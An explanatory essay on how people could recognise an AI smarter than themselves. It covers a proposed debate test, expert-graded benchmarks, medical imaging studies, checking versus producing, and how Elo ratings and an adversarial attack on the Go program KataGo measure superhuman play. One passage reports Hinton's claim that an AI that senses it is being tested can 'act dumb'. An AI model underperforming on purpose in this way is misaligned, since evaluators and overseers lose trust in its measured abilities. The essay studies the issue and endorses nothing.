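# Could people recognise a generally capable AI system, and would debating it tell them?

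## What is the debate test, and what is it meant to show?

The debate test is a proposal for judging how capable an artificial intelligence (AI) system is by arguing with it. A person and the system take opposite sides of a question, and each tries to win. According to the proposal, if the person can win consistently, the system is not yet that person's intellectual superior, and if nobody can, perhaps it has caught up with everyone. Chess and Go players learned in a similar way, by playing against programs, that the programs had overtaken them. The debate test applies the same idea to argument in general.

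The debate test is proposed because people have only their own judgement to measure a system that may exceed it. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, discussed this problem at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife in October 2026. According to ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026), he said that rats will never understand prime numbers, and that people may likewise face systems that understand things they never will. He added that if a far superior AI says something is true, you had better believe it. That advice is useful only to someone who already knows that the AI is far superior, and a listener who cannot follow its reasoning has no obvious way to find out. The debate test offers a way, because the person only has to notice who won, without grasping everything the system can work out.

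Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist who sat on the same panel, instead emphasised correct answers and procedures for checking them. A debate is not such a procedure by itself, because it can produce a winner even when nobody has the ground truth, meaning the correct answer as known independently of the debate.

### The terms

Experts do not agree on what should count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), as IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* acknowledges. Here a generally capable system, or AGI, means an AI system that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as a skilled person. Some definitions are less demanding. On IBM's account, a conscious machine with the intelligence of an "average, unremarkable human being" would qualify.

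Superintelligence means a system that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual tasks. Hinton defined it more briefly as "smarter than people" in a Guardian interview quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, but that leaves open which tasks count. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* points out that if exceeding human intelligence is enough, then a pocket calculator is already superintelligent, since no person comes near it at arithmetic. Widening the range of tasks does not quite fix the definition, because with a broad enough list one could argue that dogs qualify. The definition therefore has to specify both how many tasks count and what kind. The debate test has the same problem. Debating is one activity among many, so anyone who infers general capability from it has to explain why it is not a narrow skill like arithmetic.

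A debate here is a contest in which two sides defend opposing answers to a stated question and each must respond to the other's arguments. The debate test uses this contest to find out how good a debater the AI system is, and the answer to the question hardly matters. AI safety researchers also use the word "debate" for a method of finding out which answer is true. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes a version in which two models argue a complex question before a human judge, in the hope that the honest model can keep its story consistent more easily than the dishonest one.

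The judge decides which side won, and may be the human opponent, an audience, a panel of experts or another AI system.

To "consistently win" is to have a win rate (the share of debates that one side wins) so far above one half, over so many debates and such varied topics, that neither luck nor a favourite subject explains it. If a person and a system are equally good, so that each debate is a coin toss, the person will still win seven or more of ten debates about 17 per cent of the time by luck alone, and all ten about once in a thousand attempts.

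### Three versions of the test

In the private version, one person argues with the system and decides alone who won. Its main appeal is that anyone with access to a chatbot can do it in an evening. But the person judging the debate also took part in it. A debater who missed the decisive objection won't realise it was decisive, and a system that concedes readily will let people win with weak arguments.

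In the judged version, a third party gives the verdict, so the contestant's vanity doesn't affect the result. The judge may assess whether the arguments are sound or simply report a change of mind. A change of mind only measures persuasion, and bad arguments can persuade people too. It also matters whether the judge knows who is speaking. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025), a study of dialogue and debate with large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), people were more critical of a model's arguments when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved, so two audiences could reach different verdicts on the same debate.

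The open version claims that no member of a large pool of people can win consistently. Somebody still has to judge each debate, so the result is only as reliable as the judge. One person who wins consistently would refute the claim, but even a thousand failed challengers would not prove it, because the next might do better. A larger pool also makes it more likely that someone will win repeatedly by luck. If a thousand people, each exactly as good as the system, debate it ten times apiece, then on average about one of them will win all ten. Only a second series of debates can show whether that person has found a real weakness.

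Even a clear pass in the open version shows only that the system debates at least as well as the strongest person in the pool. The best human debater in the world would also pass, because nobody beats that person consistently. To show that it debates better than the strongest person, the system would have to win consistently.

### From passing for a person to beating one

The debate test descends from the imitation game, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to work out which is which. The machine does well if the interrogator cannot reliably tell. The game rewards resemblance to a person, so a machine gains nothing by being better than a person and may lose by it, because instantly multiplying ten-digit numbers would give it away. The debate test does not require the machine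 to pass as a person. The human debater may know that the opponent is a machine and only has to beat it.

A proposal of 2019 stands about halfway between the two. The Next Platform's *Modernizing The Turing Test For 21st Century AI* complained that Turing's test has no control groups, that no two conversations are comparable, and that most people are not qualified to interrogate a modern AI system while also listening critically to its answers. Its most telling objection is that the test takes for granted that the best an AI can do is equal a human. (Some of the other complaints, about voices and accents, apply to the article's retelling of the game, in which the hidden parties speak aloud. Turing had them type.)

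The Next Platform article based its replacement for Turing's test on Project Debater, an IBM system that argued aloud against people. In February 2019, IBM and the debate organiser Intelligence Squared staged a live contest between the system and the champion debater Harish Natarajan. Each side had four minutes to open, four to rebut and two to close, and the contest lasted about 25 minutes. IBM had not intended the system or the contest as an alternative to Turing's test, and The Next Platform admitted to "coopting the idea".

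The debate test uses a set of topics of varying difficulty. For each topic, the organisers privately record three debates: one between two people, one between two versions of the AI system, and one between a person and the system. The first two serve as controls. Each listener states a position on the topic, then watches a recording alone over the internet. Synthetic video gives both debaters the same face, voice and clothes. Afterwards, the listener reports whether their position has changed and guesses which debater was human and which was an AI. They can also answer "both" or "neither".

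The design contains two tests. The first, the guess, repeats Turing's game with a listener in place of the interrogator. If the guesses are random, the system can pass for human in that debate. The article also allowed for listeners judging the AI to be human more often than they do the human debaters, a result that, according to the article, Turing had not envisaged. The second test, the change of position, is newer, and a machine could win it outright. The result depends as much on the human debaters as on the system, so the organisers would have to control for the humans' debating skill.

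The Next Platform published a fairly detailed written plan for a judged debate with a machine, but said explicitly that the debate would not test intelligence. People now want the debate test to do exactly that. The article argued that nobody knows how to test even people for intelligence reliably, so it proposed to measure "effectiveness", meaning how well a system can get people to do something or change their minds.

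The version that depends on whether people can consistently win has no single agreed source, but parts of the reasoning appear in several places. Mind Matters' *Can a New AI Debating Program Win All the Debates?* (2021) began from Aristotle's definition of humans as the rational animal, held that debate is where human reason shows best, and inferred that programs which argue effectively would have conquered an important frontier. It did not credit Project Debater with this, since it found very little autonomy in the program. Hackaday's *Death of the Turing Test in an Age of Successful AIs* (2021) asked whether the same program would pass Turing's test, and invited readers to imagine reading a transcript of its speeches and judging whether a machine had produced it. This uses debate in the older way, as a sample of talk that might or might not sound human. In a StarTalk interview from February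 2026, Hinton made the comparison with games, asking whether programs could surpass people at language as they had at Go and chess (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026).

Hinton has also come close to stating the test itself. At a Toronto Tech Week panel in June 2025, he said of AI that had become smarter than people: "If you had an argument with them about anything, they would win the argument." The remark, which appears in Pique Newsmagazine's *AI systems may make mistakes now but are quickly getting smarter*, gives a sign by which people might recognise superintelligence, not a definition of it. He defines it as being "smarter than people".

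### What winning and losing would show

Hinton holds that a system smarter than people will win arguments with them. If he is right, a system that keeps losing arguments is not smarter than the people who beat it. But his claim does not imply that a system that keeps winning is smarter, just as a wet street does not prove that it rained.

Someone who infers "I can reliably beat it, so it is not my superior" assumes that success in debate is necessary for superiority, because a superior system would not keep losing to them. The inference "Nobody can beat it, so it is generally capable" depends on a different assumption, that being unbeatable in debate is sufficient for general capability because a system no one can beat must also be able to do most other intellectual work. One can accept either assumption and reject the other. The table compares these two inferences with two similar ones.

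| Result | Conclusion | What the inference assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can reliably beat the system | It is not my superior | Holding its own against me is necessary for being my superior | The system underperforms, I misjudge who won, or its superiority lies outside debate |
| Somebody can reliably beat it | It is not superintelligent | Holding its own against everyone is necessary for superintelligence | As above, with a different judge |
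| I cannot reliably beat it | It is my superior | Resisting me is sufficient for being my superior | We are equals, or it is better only at debating |
| Nobody can reliably beat it | It is generally capable | Resisting everyone is sufficient for general capability | Skill in debate comes without the other abilities |

A generally capable system that loses the debate would be a false negative, and a system that is not generally capable but does not lose would be a false positive.

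The table has no row for "I can reliably beat it, so it is not generally capable" because the strength of that inference depends on who is speaking. A world champion would reliably beat most skilled people too, so her victories are compatible with the system doing most things as well as a skilled person. An ordinary debater's victories would be stronger evidence against general capability, but not conclusive, since a generally capable system has to do *most* intellectual tasks well and debating might be an exception. A defender of the test can reply that debates on enough subjects require so much knowledge and reasoning that a system could hardly be bad at them and good at nearly everything else. That is plausible, but the debates themselves cannot establish that these abilities occur together.

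The inference from "nobody can beat it" relies more heavily on the same claim. Some of the support for that claim comes from sceptics. The Next Platform observed that many people believe AI will never pass a conversational test of this kind because they believe it will never reach human-level cognition. If a system did pass, anyone who reasons this way would have to accept that it has human-level cognition. A sceptic would be safer denying the connection, and *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* gives some grounds for doing so. The models in that study often swayed participants and audiences, but when LLMs had to evaluate dialogues, their agreement with human raters was close to chance. The study concludes that the models do not understand what people are asking them to do. That is a strong conclusion to draw from low agreement with raters, and it concerns models from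 2025 or earlier. Still, it is enough here that the models could persuade people without being able to assess an argument as people do, since these two skills are about as closely related as any two intellectual skills.

The inference from "I can beat it" looks stronger, but it assumes that the system is performing as well as it can. Hinton doubts that people can count on this. In the StarTalk interview he said that an AI system that senses it is being tested "can act dumb". He called this a "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. Winning every argument with such a system shows only how well it argues when it is being tested, so a person would need further evidence to know how well it can argue.

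## Why is it hard to recognise an intelligence greater than one's own?

Even when an AI system performs as well as it can, someone has to score its answers. For most intellectual work, human experts do this, either directly or by writing an answer key. This works well while the system is worse than the experts. Once it is better, they have to judge answers they could not have given themselves, and they may mark the best ones wrong.

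### Scoring a system against experts

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, David Manheim asks the reader to imagine measuring the progress of chess programs in 1970, when Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments but could not compete with grandmasters, the strongest human players. An obvious method is to have grandmasters grade possible moves, then count how often a program finds their favourite or at least avoids a blunder. Manheim thinks this would have ranked programs accurately for decades. It would have started to fail by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters favoured were not always the ones that won games. A decade later every engine was better than the best people, and the grades would have been meaningless. Chess programs could still be measured because they can play one another, and the results of those games do not depend on anyone's opinion of the moves.

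Most fields have no such contest. Developers of medical AI, for instance, measure how often a system gives the same answers as experts who have already judged the cases. If an expert prefers her own answer to a better one, the system loses a mark for giving the better one. If she can tell that two answers are good but not which is better, a brilliant system gets the same mark as a competent one.

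A test can fail to reveal superior ability even when its answer key has no mistakes. Manheim observes that both people and AI systems sometimes get perfect scores in the hardest mathematics contests, and a perfect score does not show how much harder a question the contestant could have solved. He sees a similar limit with self-driving cars, which he considers superhumanly safe already. Their accidents are easy to count, but the cars keep to the speed limit, so the counts do not show whether they would still be safer than human drivers at much higher speeds.

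A higher score also doesn't show how large the difference is. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts AI benchmarks with thermometers. One degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale, but one more point on a benchmark may reflect a very large gain in ability or almost none. People might therefore establish that a system has passed the experts without knowing by how much.

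### A cancer that no doctor can see

In Manheim's medical example, an AI system detects a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 people have scans, 20 of them have cancer, and doctors can see 15 of the cancers. A system that flags exactly those 20 people has made no mistakes. But if it is graded against the doctors' readings, five of its flags count as false alarms, and a system that copied the doctors would score higher. The perfect system would also get the same score as one that flagged the 15 visible cancers and five healthy people.

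Later diagnoses can distinguish the last two systems. If the five extra patients turn out to have cancer a year later, the first system was right. But someone has to go back to the old scans to find this out, and Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone would bother.

*Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* compared the places that two AI models marked on mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with the places where doctors later found cancer. In examinations from four years before the diagnosis, one model marked the right place in 26 and the other in 27. Radiologists who reviewed those mammograms classified 89 per cent of them as showing nothing or a minimal, non-specific sign.

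These look like Manheim's invisible cancers. But all the women in that comparison went on to have cancer, so it cannot show how often the models flag healthy women. They must do so often. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* used 129,385 examinations at Østfold Hospital in Norway and treated the top 5 per cent of AI scores as high. That is about 6,500 examinations, but the whole set included only 947 cancers, counting both those that screening detected and those that appeared before the next round. The study looked closely at women with high scores who stayed free of cancer through two more rounds of screening.

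Interval cancers, which are found between a clear screening and the next one, allow a better comparison because radiologists had already passed those mammograms as normal. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, 38 per cent of interval cancers were among the tenth of examinations with the highest AI scores. About 10 per cent would have been there by chance, so the model was responding to something the radiologists had not acted on. They may have overlooked it. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) returned to 119 interval cancers from a Swiss screening programme, and radiologists could see signs of cancer in 37 of the original mammograms.

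They still saw nothing in the other 82, and Manheim's argument depends on cases of that kind. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports 19 of them among 46 interval cancers. The AI model gave 12 of the 19 a low risk score, so it did not flag most of them either. It gave the other seven an intermediate or high score, but seven cases are too few to distinguish insight from luck. Another tool did worse, locating only 3 of 18 interval cancers in patients with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, according to *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*. AI models probably do detect some cancers before any doctor could, but they are far from the perfect system in the example, and nobody could have learned either fact without waiting for the diagnoses.

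Waiting does not help with Manheim's hardest case, a system that is better than doctors at choosing treatments. It might prescribe a drug that doctors believe would harm the patient. If they overrule it, nobody finds out what the drug would have done. A randomised trial could settle the matter, since a patient's survival does not depend on what the doctors expected, but they would first have to agree to give people a treatment they think is wrong. They could reasonably refuse, because they could not tell this system from one that made dangerous recommendations.

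### When checking is easier than producing

A later diagnosis can show that the system was right, because a doctor who could not have predicted a tumour can still recognise one. Many other tasks are also easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, the mathematician John D. Cook (2024) gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. This is practically impossible, but anyone with a computer can multiply a proposed pair and check the answer in a split second. If a system began to return correct factors, people would know that it could do something they could not, even if they had no idea how.

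Proofs have the same advantage. Finding one may take years and a new idea, but someone who never had that idea can still check that each step follows from earlier ones by known rules. Manheim therefore expects people to notice when AI becomes superhuman at mathematics, for example because it proves things that no person can prove. Forecasts are also easy to check, because when one comes due the event has either happened or not, and nobody has to assess the forecaster's reasoning. A single success could be luck, so a system would have to make many forecasts, and people would have to wait for all the outcomes.

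Checking a piece of work can be as hard as producing it, or harder. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, people can check a solution to a competition problem immediately, and with good test cases, a programmer can check code without reading it line by line. Preparation helps less with a superior system, because nobody can write the answer key for a problem that no expert can solve.

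People can check some properties of a computer program more easily than others. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see that the photographs load, but not that the site will never leak a password. One example can prove that a program has a fault, but to prove that it has none, a person must show that it handles every possible input correctly, including those an attacker would choose.

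Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, suggests in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a second AI system could point out possible bugs in code, because confirming a bug is much easier than finding it. This helps people judge the code when the second system finds a bug, but when it finds none, they can't tell whether the code is sound or the bug is too subtle for both them and the system. *The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that write software, argues that checking software is now harder than writing it. Any test is only a substitute for what the user wanted, and training a system to pass the test widens the gap between the two.

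Easy checking therefore lets people recognise a greater intelligence where some fact settles the question and they can find out that fact. In other fields it is unclear what to check. *Superhuman Isn't Well Specified* gives the example of persuasion. A system might be superhuman at getting people to donate five dollars but worse than a person at getting them to join a monastery, and its success might change if listeners knew they were talking to an AI. Whether the system is a superhuman persuader depends on which of these results matter, and people could reasonably disagree about that.

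### The chess player who had no superiors

People can refuse to accept even clear results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, illustrates this in a short story, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Its main character, Mr. Humman, is an amateur chess player who believes he belongs to the game's top tier. He also believes that nobody in this tier is simply stronger than anybody else, and that each player is better at some things and worse at others.

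When an International Master called Mr. Assi visits the town, Humman puts his own chance of winning at 40 per cent. A young woman named Tessa looks up the Elo rating Humman would need for this. Elo ratings are computed from players' results, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often each player will win. Assi is rated 2400, so Humman would need a rating of about 2330, which he does not have. Humman replies that no single number could summarise a style of play like his.

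Assi plays Humman and two others at once while editing an essay on a laptop, and wins. This doesn't trouble Humman much. The game had looked even to him until he lost his last rook near the end, so he concludes that luck more or less decided it. He even proposes that he and Assi enter competitions as a pair, so that each can cover the other's weaknesses.

Humman honestly reports what he saw. To understand why Assi's early moves were better than his own, he would have had to see what they led to many moves later, and if he could do that, he would have played better himself. Assi also hid the difference by playing mostly defensively, so that the game would last long enough for Humman to learn something. Humman concedes only that Assi is faster, which he can see by looking up from the board. When Tessa asks whether Assi's moves might also be better, he answers that he noticed no idea or rule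 he didn't already know.

In the story, Yudkowsky argues against judging a stronger player by whether the moves look impressive, but he is more hopeful about judging by results. Tessa is not a strong player and could not have explained Assi's moves either, but she correctly judges who is stronger by looking at who beats whom. Humman then applies his theory to AI, claiming that intelligence does not fall on a single scale, so nothing can be truly smarter than a human. Tessa objects that the same kind of argument would prove that a person cannot be smarter than a squirrel. Humman replies that he is smarter than a squirrel, which has no language or abstract thought, but that a species with both is already in the top tier of intelligence and cannot be surpassed.

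Many readers found Humman a caricature, and one commenter asked who in the debate over AI holds his view. Another defended part of it, arguing that one of two chess players is not always better than the other, because styles can form a cycle as in rock-paper-scissors, where the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. The commenter cited a 2020 DeepMind paper which suggests that such cycles occur among players of similar skill and become rarer as play approaches perfection. This argument does little to support Humman's view, since Assi is well above his level and style would hardly matter between them.

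It matters more outside chess. Tessa's way of comparing players works because the many small skills of chess mostly rise and fall together, and it is less clear that the skills of intellectual work in general do. An AI system could be far ahead of people in mathematics and behind them in planning a wedding. Somebody who says that it is better at some things and worse at others may be describing it accurately, or may be making the same mistake as Mr. Humman.

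### Tests for the abilities people have

Humman could at least have counted his defeats, but people who lack an ability altogether may never hold the contest in which they would lose. Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, argues that people look for intelligence only in fields they can easily understand, like the drunkard who searches for his keys under the street lamp because the light is better there. He points out that Turing's imitation game tests only for human-level intelligence in human fields. Intelligence tests have the same limitation, but it does no harm for their usual purpose of ranking people, because a question that everybody fails does not help to rank them. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says there would be no point in including tasks that no human can do.

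Yampolskiy borrows an example of a task outside human intelligence from another AI researcher, Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut them and reconnected them in a random order, the signal would contain the same information as before, but LeCun is confident that the brain would never learn to see as well with it, even if the surgeon operated in infancy. He thinks people consider their intelligence general because they cannot imagine the tasks that lie outside it. The mathematician Richard Hamming similarly suggested that, since dogs can smell odours that people cannot, there may also be thoughts that people cannot think.

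Some of Yampolskiy's own examples are more encouraging than his conclusion. He lists things that narrow AI systems can do and unaided people cannot, such as estimating a person's age and whether they smoke from an image of the retina, or working out a password from the sound of typing. People easily recognised these abilities because they could look up the patient's age and try the password. People can test for an ability they lack if they think of the question and can get the answer another way. His argument is strongest for abilities that nobody has thought to ask about. The debate test will not reveal those, because people choose the topics and have to be able to argue about them.

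### Moving the bar

People can also notice an ability and then decide that it never counted as intelligence. Yampolskiy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1998 pictured human abilities as a landscape that machines were slowly flooding. The water had long since covered arithmetic and memorisation in the valleys. It had now reached chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and people there were thinking about retreating to the peaks. Anyone who defines real intelligence as whatever machines can't yet do will never have to admit that a machine has it.

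The person who opened one online discussion of what would convince people imagined an AI company announcing a model whose writing nobody can tell from a person's. A week later, the model solves a mathematical problem that experts had not expected anyone to solve this century. He predicted that most people would still not regard it as AGI, and another participant imagined them concluding that the problem must have been easier than they thought. One participant said the average AI researcher will accept that AGI has arrived when others do, which could leave everyone waiting indefinitely if they all follow that rule.

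Hinton made a similar accusation against Noam Chomsky on the Starmus panel. He said that some linguists had denied that language models could understand and produce language in a sophisticated way even when the ability was becoming visible, and that Chomsky had not revised his position enough in light of the evidence. Infobae's *Geoffrey Hinton advierte sobre el futuro* (2026) reports that Steven Pinker agreed that people had underestimated the models, but in that account he did not endorse the criticism of Chomsky.

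Changing the test for general intelligence after a machine passes it is reasonable if the success shows that the old test was too narrow and a skilled person would pass the new one. Someone who thought in 1970 that only a generally intelligent machine could beat a grandmaster was wrong. Once they learned that a program can play superb chess and do nothing else, they would be foolish to keep treating chess as proof of general intelligence. Yampolskiy imagines a company that offers its new AI for testing. When the tester finds that it cannot multiply 317 by 913, the company replies that most people can't either, so the system is human-level. The example is a joke about the term "human-level", but it also illustrates the mistake of asking more of a machine than of a person.

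The best protection against changing one's standard later is to name the evidence in advance. One participant in the online discussion did this by asking for a system that could talk sensibly about things it had never encountered in text, such as a football match in progress, a new film or the map of an imaginary underground railway. The list may be a poor test of general capability, but once a system has done everything on it, the person who wrote it will find it harder to pretend they had always wanted something else.

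### Rats, prime numbers and belief

Hinton's remark that rats will never understand prime numbers describes a gap in intelligence that no amount of fairness or preparation would close. People that far below an AI system in intelligence could not follow its reasons even if it explained them, so he advised them simply to believe it.

In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, Manheim distinguishes superior play that people can still follow from superior thinking that they cannot understand at all. His example of the first is chess. AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person, makes moves that may look alien, but a viewer can still understand what it is doing. The second is like a rat watching a mathematician, which would understand nothing. Manheim considers it an open question whether superintelligence would be like chess in this respect, and nobody can answer it by pointing to things that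 people already understand.

ABC Color reports that Pinker, who wanted ways of checking the answers, told the same panel that the strength of science, responsible journalism and democracy lies in having ways for people to challenge and correct claims. These institutions make mistakes like everyone else, he said, but they can keep the public's trust by showing how they reached their conclusions. No one person has to understand everything for this to work. Most patients cannot follow the chemistry of a drug, so they rely on trials in which other people counted who recovered.

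Hinton's and Pinker's positions are closer than they sound. Hinton also told the panel that there is an objective truth, and that once people have agreed on the terms, the truth of a claim is not a matter of opinion. People would also need some check of the kind Pinker wants before they could safely take Hinton's advice. They could test the system on questions whose answers they can verify and, if it were almost always right, trust it on the questions they cannot. Hinton may think there is little time to build such a record. The next day, he said he did not believe people had much time left to intervene while they still understand these systems, as Magdaleno (2026) reports in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*.

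A long record of correct answers would be good evidence, but Wei's essay gives a reason not to generalise from it too far. He argues that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because training needs many quick and reliable judgements of what was right. He therefore expects systems to be much smarter at tasks that people can check than at tasks they cannot. If he is right, a system earns people's trust on the questions it answers best. It could fully deserve that trust in mathematics and still be a poor guide to questions where people cannot check its answers.

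## How do we know that chess and Go programs are superhuman?

The rules of chess and Go determine who wins, so nobody has to check the players' reasoning. A chess player wins by checkmate, or when the opponent resigns or runs out of time. A Go player wins by controlling more of the board at the end. A spectator who understands none of the moves can record the results and, after enough games, tell which player is stronger.

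### Two famous matches

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played six games in New York against Garry Kasparov, the world champion. It won two, lost one and drew three. Kasparov found its play in the second game so human that he hinted that a grandmaster had helped, which IBM denied. Everyone could see the score, even if they disagreed about where the moves came from.

Programs took longer to beat the best players at Go, which has far more possible positions than chess. Experts expected people to stay ahead for at least another decade, but in October 2015 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui. The following March it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Lee at first expected to win 5–0, or 4–1 at worst (Le Roux and Mollard, *Game over?*, 2016), but AlphaGo won 4–1.

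In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, where a professional would hardly ever have played. Commentators found the move very strange, and some at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo went on to win, and professionals came to admire the move. Experts grading each move without knowing the result might well have marked AlphaGo down for one of its best moves.

The result gave the experts a reason to look at the move again, though it did not prove the move was good, since a player can blunder and still win. Chess players have since got used to reconsidering moves in this way. Manheim observes that when a chess program recommends a move that a top grandmaster thinks is wrong, people no longer conclude that the program is wrong.

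### From results to ratings

Neither match was long enough to measure a program's strength precisely. If AlphaGo and Lee had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have won at least four of the five games about 19 per cent of the time. Elo ratings, like the ones Tessa looked up in Yudkowsky's story, combine many results and so give a better measure. They predict a player's score with this formula:

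expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, so two players with equal ratings each expect to score ½ per game. Turning the formula round gives the lead that corresponds to a score of p:

d = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

Every 400 points of Elo lead multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A player who scores 60 per cent therefore leads by about 70 points, one who scores 75 per cent by about 191, and one who scores 95 per cent by about 512. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) uses this conversion for DeepMind's AlphaZero, which won 60 of 100 Go games against its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero.

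By the same formula, AlphaGo's four wins in five games correspond to a lead of about 240 points over Lee, and Deep Blue's 3½ points out of six to a lead of about 58 over Kasparov. Both figures are very rough because the matches were so short. According to Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, by 2016 the best chess program had a rating of about 3100 and the best person about 2900, so the program would win about 76 per cent of their games. Strictly, it would score 76 per cent of the points, some of them from draws.

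Ratings also predict results between players who have never met. If Anna is rated 191 points above Ben, and Ben is rated 191 points above Carla, then Anna is 382 points above Carla and should score 90 per cent against her. This prediction assumes that whoever can beat Ben can also beat the people Ben beats.

### Programs too strong for people to measure

Matches against people stop being informative once a program wins nearly all of them. Suppose one program would win 99 per cent of its games against the world champion and another would win 99.9 per cent. The Elo formula puts the second about 400 points ahead of the first, a very large difference in strength. But in a 20-game match, even the weaker program would win every game about 82 per cent of the time, so the champion probably couldn't tell which of the two they had played.

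The Go program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Wang and colleagues calculate that this record is compatible with any true win rate from about 83 per cent upwards. A rate of 83 per cent would be a lead of about 280 points, but the record sets no upper limit on the lead. Organisers can learn somewhat more by giving the person a head start. In 2026, the leading professional Shin Jin-seo, given a two-stone advantage, beat another Go program, KataGo, 2–1. People who knew how strong KataGo was in even games found this very surprising.

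Beyond that point, people measure programs by having them play one another. Computer chess organisers run long series of games in which each program plays both colours, often from openings chosen in advance to reduce draws. Manheim notes that a grandmaster playing a program could not necessarily tell whether it was slightly or vastly superhuman. Comparisons between programs showed that chess programs did not become far better than the best grandmasters until about a decade after Deep Blue.

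Games between programs show only how their ratings differ, so comparing a program with people requires a chain of opponents that links them. Wang and colleagues built one for KataGo, a free program that was then the strongest publicly available. They assumed that ELF OpenGo would beat the world's best player at least nine times in ten, which put it about 400 points above that player's rating of 3845. They added 150 points for a later version of ELF OpenGo, observed that an early KataGo was about as strong as that version, and measured newer versions of KataGo against the early one. A program's strength also depends on how far it looks ahead, which is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before it moves. With 512 visits per move, the newest KataGo was rated about 4500, more than 600 points above any person.

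A chain of this kind can give bad results if two linked players are too far apart in strength. Wang and colleagues also estimated the strength of a copy of AlphaZero in several ways. Linking it to people through an older program called Pachi gave a rating of 3813, close to that of the best player in the world. Linking it through a still weaker program, GnuGo, gave 3174, a rating in the top 300. The copy was 1,868 points ahead of the version of Pachi they used, so Pachi should score about one point in 47,000 games. Nobody can measure a lead that large by having the two programs play each other, for the same reason that the champion could not tell 99 per cent from 99.9.

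### Beating KataGo without playing well

Wang and colleagues looked for a weakness that KataGo's rating might not reflect by training a second program, the attacker, purely to beat KataGo. Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, but the attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. This required the researchers to run the network on any position, but not to see inside it. They started the attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones whenever its win rate was high enough.

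The first attacker exploited how Go games end. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass. KataGo, playing without looking ahead, would pass when it seemed to have an overwhelming lead. But under the rules used for computer Go, it got no points for territory where the attacker had left scattered stones. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of these games. Human players would normally have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and given KataGo the win, so one could call this a loophole in the scoring. After the researchers closed it by forbidding KataGo to pass too early, the attacker lost 1,000 games out of 1,000.

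They then trained a new attacker against the corrected program, and it found a real weakness in KataGo's play. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker builds a small group that looks doomed and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a closed ring, which the attacker slowly surrounds from outside. Someone who has played Go for a few months could see the danger and save the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until about a move before it loses the ring and, as a result, the game.

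This second attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays far above the level of any person. Searching further ahead helped KataGo only a little. At ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost and gave it a billion visits to find a move that would have saved it, but it chose a losing move in all five.

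The attacker plays Go very badly, although the Elo formula would put a player who beats KataGo 97.3 per cent of the time more than 600 points above it. In a month on a public Go server, the attacker played over 2,300 games and earned a beginner's rank. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, beat both attackers, the first by more than 250 points on the board, as the game records in *Human games* show. The results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors: a novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo, which is far stronger than any person, beats the novice.

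### Kellin Pelrine's wins

A person can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on the server at the time. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Shin Jin-seo, by contrast, had needed a two-stone head start himself to beat KataGo in a normal match. Pelrine later beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits per move.

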